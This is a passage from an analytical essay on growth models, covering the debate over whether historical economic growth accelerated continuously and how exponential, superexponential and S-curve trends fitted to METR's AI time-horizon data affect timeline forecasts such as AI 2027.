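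### What the data before 1700 can show

A single continuous trend appears to fit the historical data very well when charted. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, in which growth rates rise roughly linearly with the size of the world economy. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) instead plots the economy's doubling time, which follows a nearly perfect straight line toward zero in the early 21st century.

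Garfinkel's main objection is that many of the early figures are guesses. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Scholars who fill gaps in the data often rely on their own ideas of how populations grow, so a curve fitted to their estimates may partly reflect those ideas.

Garfinkel fitted (dP/dt)/P = aP^b to estimates of population P up to 1700 and got a confidence interval for b from about −0.2 to 0.5. At the lower end, each doubling of the population takes 15% longer than the one before, and at the upper end it takes 29% less time. The interval includes exponential growth (b = 0) but not Kremer's law (b = 1).

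The Savage–Dickey ratio converts this interval into odds. If it is a 95% interval and the uncertainty is normal, the estimate of b is 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.18. A uniform prior on b from 0 to 1 then gives odds of about 2 to 1 for exponential growth, and a uniform prior from −1 to 1 gives about 3 to 1. Compared with b fixed at exactly 1, the odds for exponential growth are tens of thousands to 1. Taken at face value, the figures are strong evidence against Kremer's exact law before 1700 but hardly any evidence against a milder acceleration. Roodman objected that Garfinkel's draft mostly tested b = 1, even though any b above 0 leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He also gave his own regression little weight because the data were so poor.

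Christiano thought that regressing yearly growth rates was a bad method anyway, since it is so sensitive to noise. He preferred to compare growth over long stretches. If population grew fivefold from AD 0 to 1700, and had grown at that same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown by a factor of

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

in those earlier years. Estimates for 10,000 BC are uncertain, but not by that much. The usual figures of about 4 million people then and 170 million in AD 1 amount to roughly a 40-fold rise, so growth must have sped up somewhere in between.

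But the check depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 0. If that estimate is too low, and population only doubled between AD 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100 for the earlier period. Christiano found this far more plausible, and it would mean that growth might not have accelerated at all. He conceded that errors of this size were quite possible and would remove one of the data points in favour of continuous acceleration.

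Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon studies, which use the number of dated remains from each period as a stand-in for population. Several regions show a distinct surge, and the researchers usually attribute it to the start of intensive agriculture. Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's work. Christiano was doubtful, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind, and because "intensive agriculture" seemed to begin wherever the curve turned upward. Garfinkel put about a one-third probability on the radiocarbon data being more or less useless for this question.

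Even good data on total output could miss an acceleration in one sector. The economic historian Anton Howes noted that a spectacular improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming.

### The argument over simplicity

Christiano concluded that discarding the figures for AD 1 to 1500 "mostly pushes us back towards our prior", which he thought favoured continuous acceleration. Garfinkel seemed to find three exponentials more probable in advance, but that model has many more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is false. Even setting aside the parameter count, Christiano saw no reason to think two sudden jumps more likely than a continuous, noisy rise.

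Another commenter found the argument from parameters "only mildly compelling" and wrote that evidence about similar systems should easily outweigh the difference in complexity. Christiano replied that he meant something more basic. Even if the two families of models start with equal probability, any particular version of three exponentials starts out less probable because its extra parameters are uncertain. The commenter agreed, adding that "some large jumps happened" deserved much more probability than any specific set of three.

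Christiano's argument describes the Occam factor informally. To see how large the factor could be here, suppose a forecaster adds one new mode to an exponential, which requires a switching date and a new doubling time. The date could fall anywhere in 12,000 years and the data narrow it to a 400-year range, which gives a factor of 1/30. The doubling time could be anything from 1 to 10,000 years, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, and the data fix it to within a factor of two, which gives another factor of 1/13. The extra mode then has to make the data about 400 times as probable to offset this combined penalty. If the forecaster already knew the date to within a thousand years and the doubling time to within a factor of ten, the penalty would shrink to about 1/8. Its size therefore depends heavily on whether the forecaster has good reasons, independent of the growth figures, to expect a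 jump at about that time.

Christiano doubted that anyone had such reasons. He argued that people take three exponentials seriously because of a general sense that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sharp breaks. In his view, that sense rests on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel had dismissed in the population figures, and Garfinkel could not use such guesswork to propose the model and then ignore it as evidence. Christiano also thought that three exponentials were a terrible fit for the period since 1500, the only one with fairly reliable data.

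Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like the sum of two exponentials. The figures after 1500 were also less reliable than they seemed. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. American crops such as potatoes and maize had also raised populations in Europe and Asia, and this could have been a one-off event rather than part of a trend.

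His positive case was that industrialisation changed the economy so much that different rules for growth afterwards did not seem strange to him. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Transport moved at the speed of wind and animals, most people worked in farming and had no education, and organised research hardly existed. Christiano objected that a long list of causes weakens the case for a jump. If seven things drive growth and each changes at its own time, total growth changes gradually. A sudden jump requires them to change together, and the list does not explain why they would.

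Garfinkel answered that one can believe the changes happened together without knowing why, and gave the historian Robert Allen's example of how one change could lead to another. In that example, expanding trade raised wages in England, which also had unusually cheap coal, so labour-saving machines paid off there earlier than elsewhere. As manufacturing and trade grew, more people could read and calculate, and eventually research became worth paying for. Christiano responded that if growth had already accelerated a great deal before this tipping point, the earlier acceleration was what he wanted to forecast.

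In a later edit to his reply, Garfinkel wrote that he did not find the jump much more plausible than noisy hyperbolic growth, but that without good long-run data he considered the two at least comparably plausible. He thought that historians' narratives, the differences between modern and premodern economies, and the variation between countries today "count for at least as much as the simplicity prior".

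These three kinds of evidence are not equally strong. Most historians' accounts start from the fact that an industrial revolution happened in Britain around 1800, so they are hardly independent predictions of its date. But they are evidence against Kremer's mechanism, because Britain produced most of the key inventions even though China had similar technology and about thirty times as many people. Kremer's theory is about the world as a whole, and with enough noise it can allow for one country getting lucky, but it gives no reason to expect that country to be small. The comparison between countries is better evidence for jumps because it has many cases, and it indicates that removing a barrier can raise growth abruptly. South Korea's economy, for example, may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, with no advantage in scale that could explain the difference.

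Roodman added that neither side had defined what counts as a good fit. Any curve f can be written into the model y = f(t) + e, with the error term e defined as whatever difference remains between the curve and the data. The comparison is meaningful only if the model also specifies how the errors behave, for instance that they are independent. If a curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps rising, all the later errors have the same sign, which is unlikely if they are independent. Roodman said Kremer's was the only earlier paper he had found that dealt with this properly.

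Roodman tested his own model by fitting it to output up to 1700 and checking how surprising the figure for 1820 was. The model gave a probability of about 10% to a value that far from its prediction, which is a mild sign that growth accelerates in bursts. He was open to this, and even to the possibility that all the bursts are over, but he knew of no short equation that produces them. A sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that every later revolution was already present on a tiny scale 12,000 years ago and took a long time to become visible. Garfinkel pointed to economic models that do produce jumps, such as one in which an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology is good enough, though he did not fully believe any of them.

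### How likely is another acceleration?

Garfinkel and Christiano disagreed more about the past than about the future. Christiano thought that acceleration happens somewhat randomly, on a timescale set by the current growth rate, so each doubling of output brings a significant chance of it. A theory of distinct revolutions could improve on this if it explained when they happen and how large they are. Christiano argued that a theory that adds revolutions without explaining them leads back to "sometimes acceleration happens, maybe it will happen soon?" Garfinkel granted this and suggested that the more ignorant view might be the correct one.

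He thought that even a forecaster who knew only that growth rates have jumped twice in human history should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. Extrapolating a hyperbolic trend would give a higher probability. Roodman noted that Hanson's model can produce much the same outcome as a hyperbolic trend. If the next growth mode doubles output every few days or weeks, the one after that could arrive within days and double output every few seconds.

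Another participant in the discussion explained that these estimates depend on what a forecaster assumes is constant. Between 10,000 BC and 1700, world population doubled about seven times before growth took off. If an acceleration is equally likely in every doubling, at one per seven doublings, and world output keeps growing at 3% a year, the chance of another by 2100 is about 35%. If it is equally likely in every year, at one per 11,700 years, the chance is about 0.6%. Both assumptions have the same number of parameters and take their rate from a single event, so a forecaster cannot choose between them by counting parameters. Christiano's approach makes the first assumption, and it also gives recent history more weight because the economy has doubled so often in the last two centuries.

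The continuous trend also fits recent history badly. A reader's comment on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* gives world product in 1955 as 5,430 billion dollars at 1990 prices, growing at a little under 6% a year. After output had doubled four more times, growth was almost 50% lower. In earlier history, four doublings had always brought a clear increase in growth. Christiano accepted that this slowdown is unlikely under continuous acceleration, but thought Hanson's model had trouble with it too. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of over 11% a year, which the world economy has never reached.

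Christiano summed up his conclusion from historical extrapolation as "maybe, maybe not". He still thought this was an important change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly concludes that past data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

### A simple law that fitted well and failed

Garfinkel also distrusted simple laws for a reason that applies well beyond economic history. When the growth rate of something has recently risen, a hyperbolic curve is often the simplest one that fits acceptably. He suspected that its forecasts would usually be poor, because the rise is more often a one-time change than part of a continuing acceleration. He gave no statistics for this, but world population is a well-known example.

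In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted estimates of world population over about two thousand years with

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. Population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The formula has only three fitted numbers, and it corresponds to a p of about 2, the same value that Kremer later derived from theory.

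| Year | Von Foerster's law (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For the first three decades, population was higher than the law predicted. It grew by slightly more than 2% a year in the 1960s, when the formula predicted about 1.6%, so a forecaster updating on that decade's figures would have become more confident in a singularity. Growth then slowed, although the law predicted that it would speed up. The growth rate fell below the predicted rate in about the mid-1970s, but the population stayed above the predicted total until the mid-1990s, so anyone who compared only the totals would have noticed the failure about twenty years late.

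The law failed because the feedback loop behind it broke. In that loop, as Cold Takes describes it, more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. During the 20th century, families in country after country began to have fewer children as they became richer, so extra output raised incomes instead of population. Slate Star Codex dates the end of the trend toward an economic singularity to around 1960.

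Nothing in the shape of the population curve before 1960 indicated that growth would slow. A forecaster could have anticipated the slowdown by asking whether people would always have more children as their incomes rose, since in several countries they already did not. In Kremer's paper, population growth falls once incomes are high enough, so his theory does not predict an infinite population, although its simplest equation does.

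Von Foerster's forecast is only one case, and people remember it because it was so dramatic. It shows that a short equation that fits two thousand years of data well can fail within a generation, but not how often such equations fail. It also doesn't show what would happen if higher output again led to more workers. AI systems that can do research are workers of this kind, since more output can supply the chips and electricity to run more of them without anyone having more children. The case for AI-driven explosive growth relies on this substitution, so the demographic reason for von Foerster's failure does not apply to it, though other links between output and growth could still fail.

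### Is exponential growth the right default?

*Additive Growth* (2022), by the economist Thomas Philippon, found that since the Second World War total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, had grown by roughly constant amounts in many countries, not by constant percentages. Straight-line forecasts were also more accurate than exponential ones. This work calls into question the treatment of exponential growth as the plain alternative to acceleration, which both sides of the 2020 debate shared.

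In the terms used for AI capability, this is p = 0 instead of p = 1. Productivity that grows by 2% a year now will grow by only 1% a year once it has doubled. Living standards grow somewhat faster than productivity, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. If capital earns a third of income, output per worker in the long run rises with productivity to the power of 1.5. Its yearly gains therefore keep rising in absolute terms, but its percentage growth still falls towards zero.

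A simplicity prior does not help choose between linear and exponential productivity growth, because both models have a starting level and one rate. Someone who puts most of the prior on exponential growth because it is simple would have to give the linear model the same credit for simplicity, and the linear model performed better on Philippon's data.

Over longer periods, Philippon found that the size of the yearly gain had increased a few times, which he connected with technologies that many industries can use. This raises a dispute similar to the one between Garfinkel and Christiano, because a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look exponential over a long period. An exponential describes the whole period with two parameters, while each new line adds two more, a date and a slope.

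The finding also depends on the choice of variable. Economists can write the same production function with technology that multiplies only labour. If capital earns a third of income, this measure of technology equals total factor productivity to the power of 1.5, so the two cannot both grow linearly. They can both grow exponentially, since any power of an exponential is also an exponential. This makes exponential growth a convenient default, but not more likely to be true.

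## Can data on AI capabilities tell the growth models apart?

Records of AI progress are more reliable than guesses about ancient populations, but they cover only a few years. METR's time horizons start with GPT-2 in 2019. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trends to METR's data and found that all four described the past about equally well. Three of them reached a 125-year time horizon, with average arrival dates between December 2029 and July 2032. The fourth levelled off and almost never reached it. Moss concluded that forecasters have to choose between the trends using their priors.

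### Four trends through the same data

METR first estimates each AI system's time horizon and then fits the trend. Moss did both in one Bayesian model, using item-response theory, a method from educational testing. A student's raw exam score depends on which questions happened to be on the exam, so test designers estimate the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. Here the AI systems are the students and METR's tasks are the questions:

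log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty).

Discrimination measures how sharply a task separates strong systems from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time the task takes a person, with a random amount added for each task. These random amounts vary enough that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for an AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

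An AI system's ability depends on its release date, again plus a random amount, since systems released on the same day can differ. Each of the four trends relates ability to the date in a different way. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially, because a task's difficulty follows the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. The dates below are for 50% success, with 95% intervals.

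| Trend in ability | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth) | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic (superexponential) | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law (can bend either way) | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
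| Saturating (S-curve) | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss's power law raises time to a power, so it differs from dA/dt = kA^p and has no singularity. The data shifted it towards acceleration. Moss connects the 125-year level with the automated coder in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

The four trends differ by at most about 6 points on ELPD-LOO, the leave-one-out measure of predictive accuracy. They were fitted to METR's newer data set, which leaves out the early systems. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that older data were available and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss refitted the trends to all the data, the largest difference fell to about 3 points.

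A leave-one-out score does not convert into odds, and it may also be a weak test of the trend here. If each left-out point is one system's result on one task, the system's results on its other tasks still determine its estimated ability, so the trend hardly affects the prediction. A stronger test would leave out whole AI systems, especially the newest, and predict their results from their release dates. METR's public data contain thousands of task attempts but only 26 systems, and the number of systems limits how well the data can determine the trend's shape.

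The priors may matter more than Moss expected. He took them from AI coding tools and did not check how much the results depend on them, because he thought that so much data would outweigh them. This is plausible for the task difficulties, but the quadratic term is estimated from only a few systems, so the width of its prior could matter a good deal.

Moss also tried a trend with a singularity at an unknown date, but fitting it to the data barely changed the prior probabilities for that date. A simple singular trend shows how this can happen. Suppose the time horizon is proportional to 1/(T − t)^n, where T is the date of the singularity, and n is set so that the horizon was doubling every 4.3 months at the start of 2026, which is Moss's estimate for the exponential trend (interval 3.7 to 5.1). The horizon then doubled 4.5 times during 2024 and 2025 if the singularity comes at the start of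 2030, and 5.2 times if it comes at the start of 2040. Growth over those two years differs by a factor of 1.6 between the two cases, while METR's confidence interval for a single system often spans a factor of two in each direction.

### What the weights do to the forecast

Moss did not mix the exponential trend with the quadratic one, but his intervals allow a rough calculation. It treats the wait from the start of 2026 until the 125-year crossing as lognormal, which allows for the longer tail of late dates, and matches each trend's 95% interval. The median wait is then 6.52 years for the exponential trend and 3.97 years for the quadratic one. The standard deviations of the logarithm are 0.091 and 0.228. January 2031 is five years after the start, so the chances of crossing before then are

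exponential: Φ((ln 5 − ln 6.52) / 0.091) = Φ(−2.93) ≈ 0.2%

quadratic: Φ((ln 5 − ln 3.97) / 0.228) = Φ(1.01) ≈ 84%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Weight on exponential | Weight on quadratic | Chance of a 125-year horizon before January 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% |
| 10% | 90% | 76% |

The approximation reproduces Moss's average date for the exponential trend and comes within two months of Moss's average date for the quadratic trend. Using normal instead of lognormal distributions changes the results by at most about two percentage points. Moving ten percentage points of weight from one trend to the other changes the forecast by a little over eight, so most of the disagreement about weights carries over to the forecast.

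The choice among accelerating trends matters too, though less. An even split between the exponential and the quadratic gives 42%, and replacing the quadratic with the power law lowers this to 33%. Putting 20% on the saturating trend and dividing the rest equally between the exponential and the quadratic gives 34%.

The dates also depend on the success rate the forecaster requires and on how the forecaster defines it. Moss distinguishes two meanings of an 80% time horizon. In the typical sense, the AI has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. In the marginal sense, it has an 80% chance on a randomly picked task of that length, and the unusually hard tasks shorten the horizon. Under the exponential trend, the horizon reaches 125 years in December 2032 in the typical sense and in August 2034 in the marginal sense. Under the quadratic trend, the dates are February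 2030 and December 2030, respectively.

Moss first argued that METR's 80% horizons were of the typical kind and about ten times too long. Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal kind. Moss then withdrew the claim that the horizons were typical, but still doubted that they were marginal. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons for recent systems about twice as long as METR's. These estimates disagree widely about the level of the curve, but the level affects the dates less than the shape does. Changing the definition moves Moss's dates for these two trends by 10 to 20 months, while changing from exponential to quadratic moves them by 34 to 44 months.

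### A break in 2024 or a steady acceleration?

None of Moss's four trends fits the older systems well, because METR's points have a visible kink around 2024. Moss wanted to try two straight lines that meet at a break, but the computation took too long. A data science student who built on his work later fitted such a line. The break fell in early 2024, and the line was more than seven times as steep after it as before. When compared with a single straight line, the broken line received 64% of the stacking weight. The student called this a lean towards the broken line, since the two fitted almost equally well. A stacking weight is also not the probability that a break happened.

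Other measures show a change at about the same time. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

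Either steady acceleration or a single break could produce a series of shrinking doubling times. A break would do so because fits that start later include less of the slow period before it. Suppose releases were evenly spaced and both explanations match the first and last of METR's figures. Steady acceleration then implies a doubling time of about 100 days since 2023, and a single break at the start of 2024 implies about 110. METR's actual figure is 131 days, which is further from both predictions than they are from each other.

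The size of the bend also depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions alone added 1.3 to 1.9 doublings to the measured progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR's earlier hint of a speed-up had even weaker support, since it rested on six data points (*METR Time Horizons*, 2026).

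Simplicity favours steady acceleration, at least if one counts parameters, because the quadratic has three and the model with two exponentials has four. The Occam factor can widen the gap. If the break between the exponentials could have come at any time in seven years and the data place it within half a year, the break date alone lowers that model's marginal likelihood by a factor of 14. Christiano used the same reasoning against modelling economic history as three exponential modes. For AI, it leads to a faster forecast, because steady acceleration keeps shortening the doubling time, while a model with a past break holds it constant from now on.

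For the next few years, however, the two forecasts can be close. Going from a one-month horizon to a 125-year horizon takes about 10.6 doublings. Moss's quadratic trend gets there in 25 months. An exponential takes 31 months with a doubling time of 89 days, about 45 with Moss's own 4.3 months, and 68 with METR's long-run 196 days. A forecaster who accepts only exponential growth therefore still has to decide which years to fit. That choice can move the forecast by 37 months, compared with the 6 months between the quadratic and the fastest exponential.

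A forecaster who had a reason to expect a break in 2024 would penalise it much less. The best-known candidate for such a reason is training AI systems to reason through a problem before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1. But the preview version of o1 came out in September 2024, several months after the break dates that Epoch and the student found. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024, and suggests another cause for the speed-up, the growing share of computing power that companies use for reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is sizable. If this is right, the fast exponential is temporary, and neither a quadratic nor a simple broken line will forecast well.

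The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic may be a second break. According to 80,000 Hours, the company's test scores, which include internal models more capable than any public model, suddenly began to rise more steeply around October 2025, and METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders could miss this because the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. Epoch's public index is consistent with his point about public models, since it was still rising by about 14 points a year in data up to September 2026.

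Two breaks in under two years make a series of exponentials look less natural. Each break adds a date and a rate, so the series now needs six parameters, while the quadratic needs three. Still, METR's range for the second speed-up goes down to 1.3, and the two changes may have different causes. METR attributes most of the recent change to AI systems helping with research, a process that could reinforce itself. The 2024 change may have come from better training methods, which would not by themselves imply another acceleration.

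### A forecast of a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau just as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a simple S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 systems that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The inflection point of such a curve is where growth stops speeding up in absolute terms. METR had placed it far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' fit put it on 6 June 2025.

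Ge and colleagues' main model multiplied the quality of the underlying language model by a term for reasoning, which applied only to systems trained to reason. Each factor followed its own S-curve, with the inflection on 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. Ge and colleagues wrote that progress would plateau unless a new breakthrough raised capabilities as reasoning had.

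They supported this with a theorem about the product of several S-curves that reach their inflection points one after another. The product grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as each curve saturates, and finally stops growing. This makes a plateau look like a natural end to exponential growth. But because the percentage growth rate in the theorem can only fall, the fitted model relies on its reasoning term switching on to reproduce the faster growth of 2024.

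The mean squared error was 27 for the simple S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warned that the comparison with METR was not rigorous, because their models had more parameters and they scored all the models on the data used to fit them. The two-part model uses six parameters to describe its trend, compared with two for the exponential, and the data cover only 15 systems.

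The way errors were measured also favoured the S-curve, for a reason unrelated to parameters. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so a twofold error counts the same at every level. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, so a four-minute error counts the same for GPT-5, whose horizon is about three hours, as for GPT-4, whose entire horizon is four minutes. As a result, the last few systems largely determine which curve scores best. A curve chosen this way can fit the latest points closely and still be wrong about the growth rate.

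Later systems test both forecasts. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In June 2025 the simple curve was still below GPT-5's three hours, so its ceiling could not be much above six hours. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, at about 12 hours. By May, Claude Mythos Preview could complete some tasks of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026).

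The two-part model allowed more growth. Extending GPT-5's three-hour time horizon at METR's original seven-month doubling time gives about nine hours in July 2026. The reasoning part was then halfway to its ceiling, which left room for roughly one more doubling, to about 18 hours. METR's November update put the best systems at about one working week. The time horizon did not plateau when the model predicted, though the exact size of the error is uncertain because the task suite had changed and long horizons are hard to measure.

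Ge and colleagues presented their model as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and called for testing the competing models against later data. So far the exponential has predicted better. An S-curve with a higher ceiling is still possible, because it would fit the same points. The data also don't refute the claim that growth needs new breakthroughs, since one can always count the latest advance as another breakthrough and add another S-curve. But each addition brings new parameters, and a model that gains a component whenever growth continues cannot predict when growth will stop.

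### What METR's tasks can measure

Forecasters will need measurements of longer time horizons to tell the growth models apart, and METR is least certain about those measurements. METR warned on its tracker that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it used until November 2026. To estimate a system's 50% time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system usually fails, and by early 2026 the best systems were solving some of the hardest tasks.

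In a March 2026 note, METR examined how the estimates depend on its own choices. No task in the suite took a person more than 30 hours. METR had also just removed a penalty term that it had mistakenly included in its curve fits. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed those of earlier systems less, so the error had made progress look slightly faster than it was.

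Removing the public tasks changed Opus 4.6's time horizon the most, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of tasks about machine learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the high scores were probably genuine. On all tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon was about double that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. On private tasks alone, the increase would be only about a fifth, assuming that GPT-5.2's score changes little without the public tasks, as was true of most systems. A few tasks can therefore determine whether the newest data point looks like an acceleration.

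Easy tasks can also distort the estimate. METR's method assumes that success becomes almost certain as tasks get very short, but AI systems sometimes fail trivial ones. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. The failures on short tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved its 50% point to longer tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 35%.

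Many long tasks have no recorded human completion time, so researchers estimate one. METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be the ones researchers overestimated most, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest systems. METR's rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Most such corrections reduce the newest values more than the older ones, so they weaken the case for recent acceleration without removing the long-run growth.

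In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped a different assumption, that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In their results, the step from 3 to 30 minutes is easy because difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Their method predicted the chance of success on families of tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did on all 12 of their measures. They did not dispute the exponential trend.

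The flat stretch does not explain the 2024 break. Systems of the GPT-4 era had time horizons in this range, so the speed-up might only have meant that half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute ones. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these scores matched the points on METR's logarithmic plot almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so they have nearly the same bend.

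A similar stretch could mislead forecasters later. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than the present ones. If month-long tasks turn out to be only slightly harder for an AI than week-long ones, the time horizon will rise sharply while ability grows at its usual pace. If they are much harder, the horizon will stall. A forecaster who fitted a growth model to horizons alone would mistake the first case for an acceleration in ability and the second for a plateau.

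METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public AI systems and concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The updated suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the systems were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. For example, METR asked the systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

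The new horizon of about a working week does little to distinguish the growth models. If the horizon grew from GPT-5.2's six hours in December 2025 at Moss's constant doubling time of 4.3 months, it would reach about 35 hours by November 2026. If the doubling time had shortened to 3.6 months, it would reach about 50 hours. Both are close to a working week, and the difference between them is smaller than METR's usual margin of error.

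Data from inside companies could show whether the trend holds for ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it does not. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Some of the underlying figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). From March to October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

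These figures give different growth rates at different success levels. A logistic curve through each month's two values puts the 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. These horizons are far shorter than METR's but grow at a similar rate. Extending the same curves to 80% success gives roughly 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a slight increase that fits Naam's complaint. The 80% values lie far outside the range of tasks that OpenAI reported, so they are only rough estimates. Even so, a forecaster would find support for METR's exponential in the 50% values and a near plateau in the 80% values.

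## How much weight should faster-than-exponential growth get in timeline forecasts?

Moss found that METR's data fit exponential and accelerating trends about equally well, so forecasters have to weigh the two on other grounds. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, first published its weights in April 2025, when it released *AI 2027* and the forecasts behind it. In that scenario, AI takes over coding in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. The group has publicly revised its weights several times since, but it has always given acceleration a lot of weight, mainly because of an argument about how the time horizon must eventually behave.

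### The prior behind AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 15 minutes for the best model in March 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first doubling to take about 4.5 months and divided their probability among three shapes for later growth. Lifland gave 45% to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. Jurkovic gave them 40%, 50% and 10%, respectively.

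In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which corresponds to a growth exponent p of about 1.15. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Ten doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9^10) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 26 months,

compared with 40 months at a constant doubling time. Infinitely many take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. So when the exponential curve has grown about a thousandfold, the accelerating one has just reached infinity.

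The two forecasters also disagreed about the horizon length a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was 10 years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. The table uses their starting values and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Shape | Probability (Lifland, Jurkovic) | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 45%, 40% | 29 | 37 |
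| Constant doubling time | 45%, 50% | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 10%, 10% | 71 | 168 |

Choosing the exponential over the accelerating curve moves the forecast date back by 16 months at Jurkovic's threshold and 36 months at Lifland's. The delay is longer at Lifland's because that threshold requires 16 doublings instead of 10, and the choice of curve changes the date more the further a forecaster has to extrapolate.

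Lifland's weights were also close to the point where the median is most sensitive to them. If every other parameter were certain, a 55% weight on acceleration would put the median at 37 months, but a 45% weight would put it at 73 months, because only 45% of the probability would fall by month 37. Uncertainty about the other parameters smooths out this jump in the real model, but shifting a few percentage points between growth shapes can still move the median a long way.

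The model then speeds up all three curves to account for AI helping with AI research, so even its "exponential" case accelerates in calendar time. The 45% is the probability that each doubling of the horizon also requires less AI progress than the last. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's later comparison of its models, reports that with AI's help included and all parameters at their medians, a superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 in the superexponential case and September 2028 in the exponential one.

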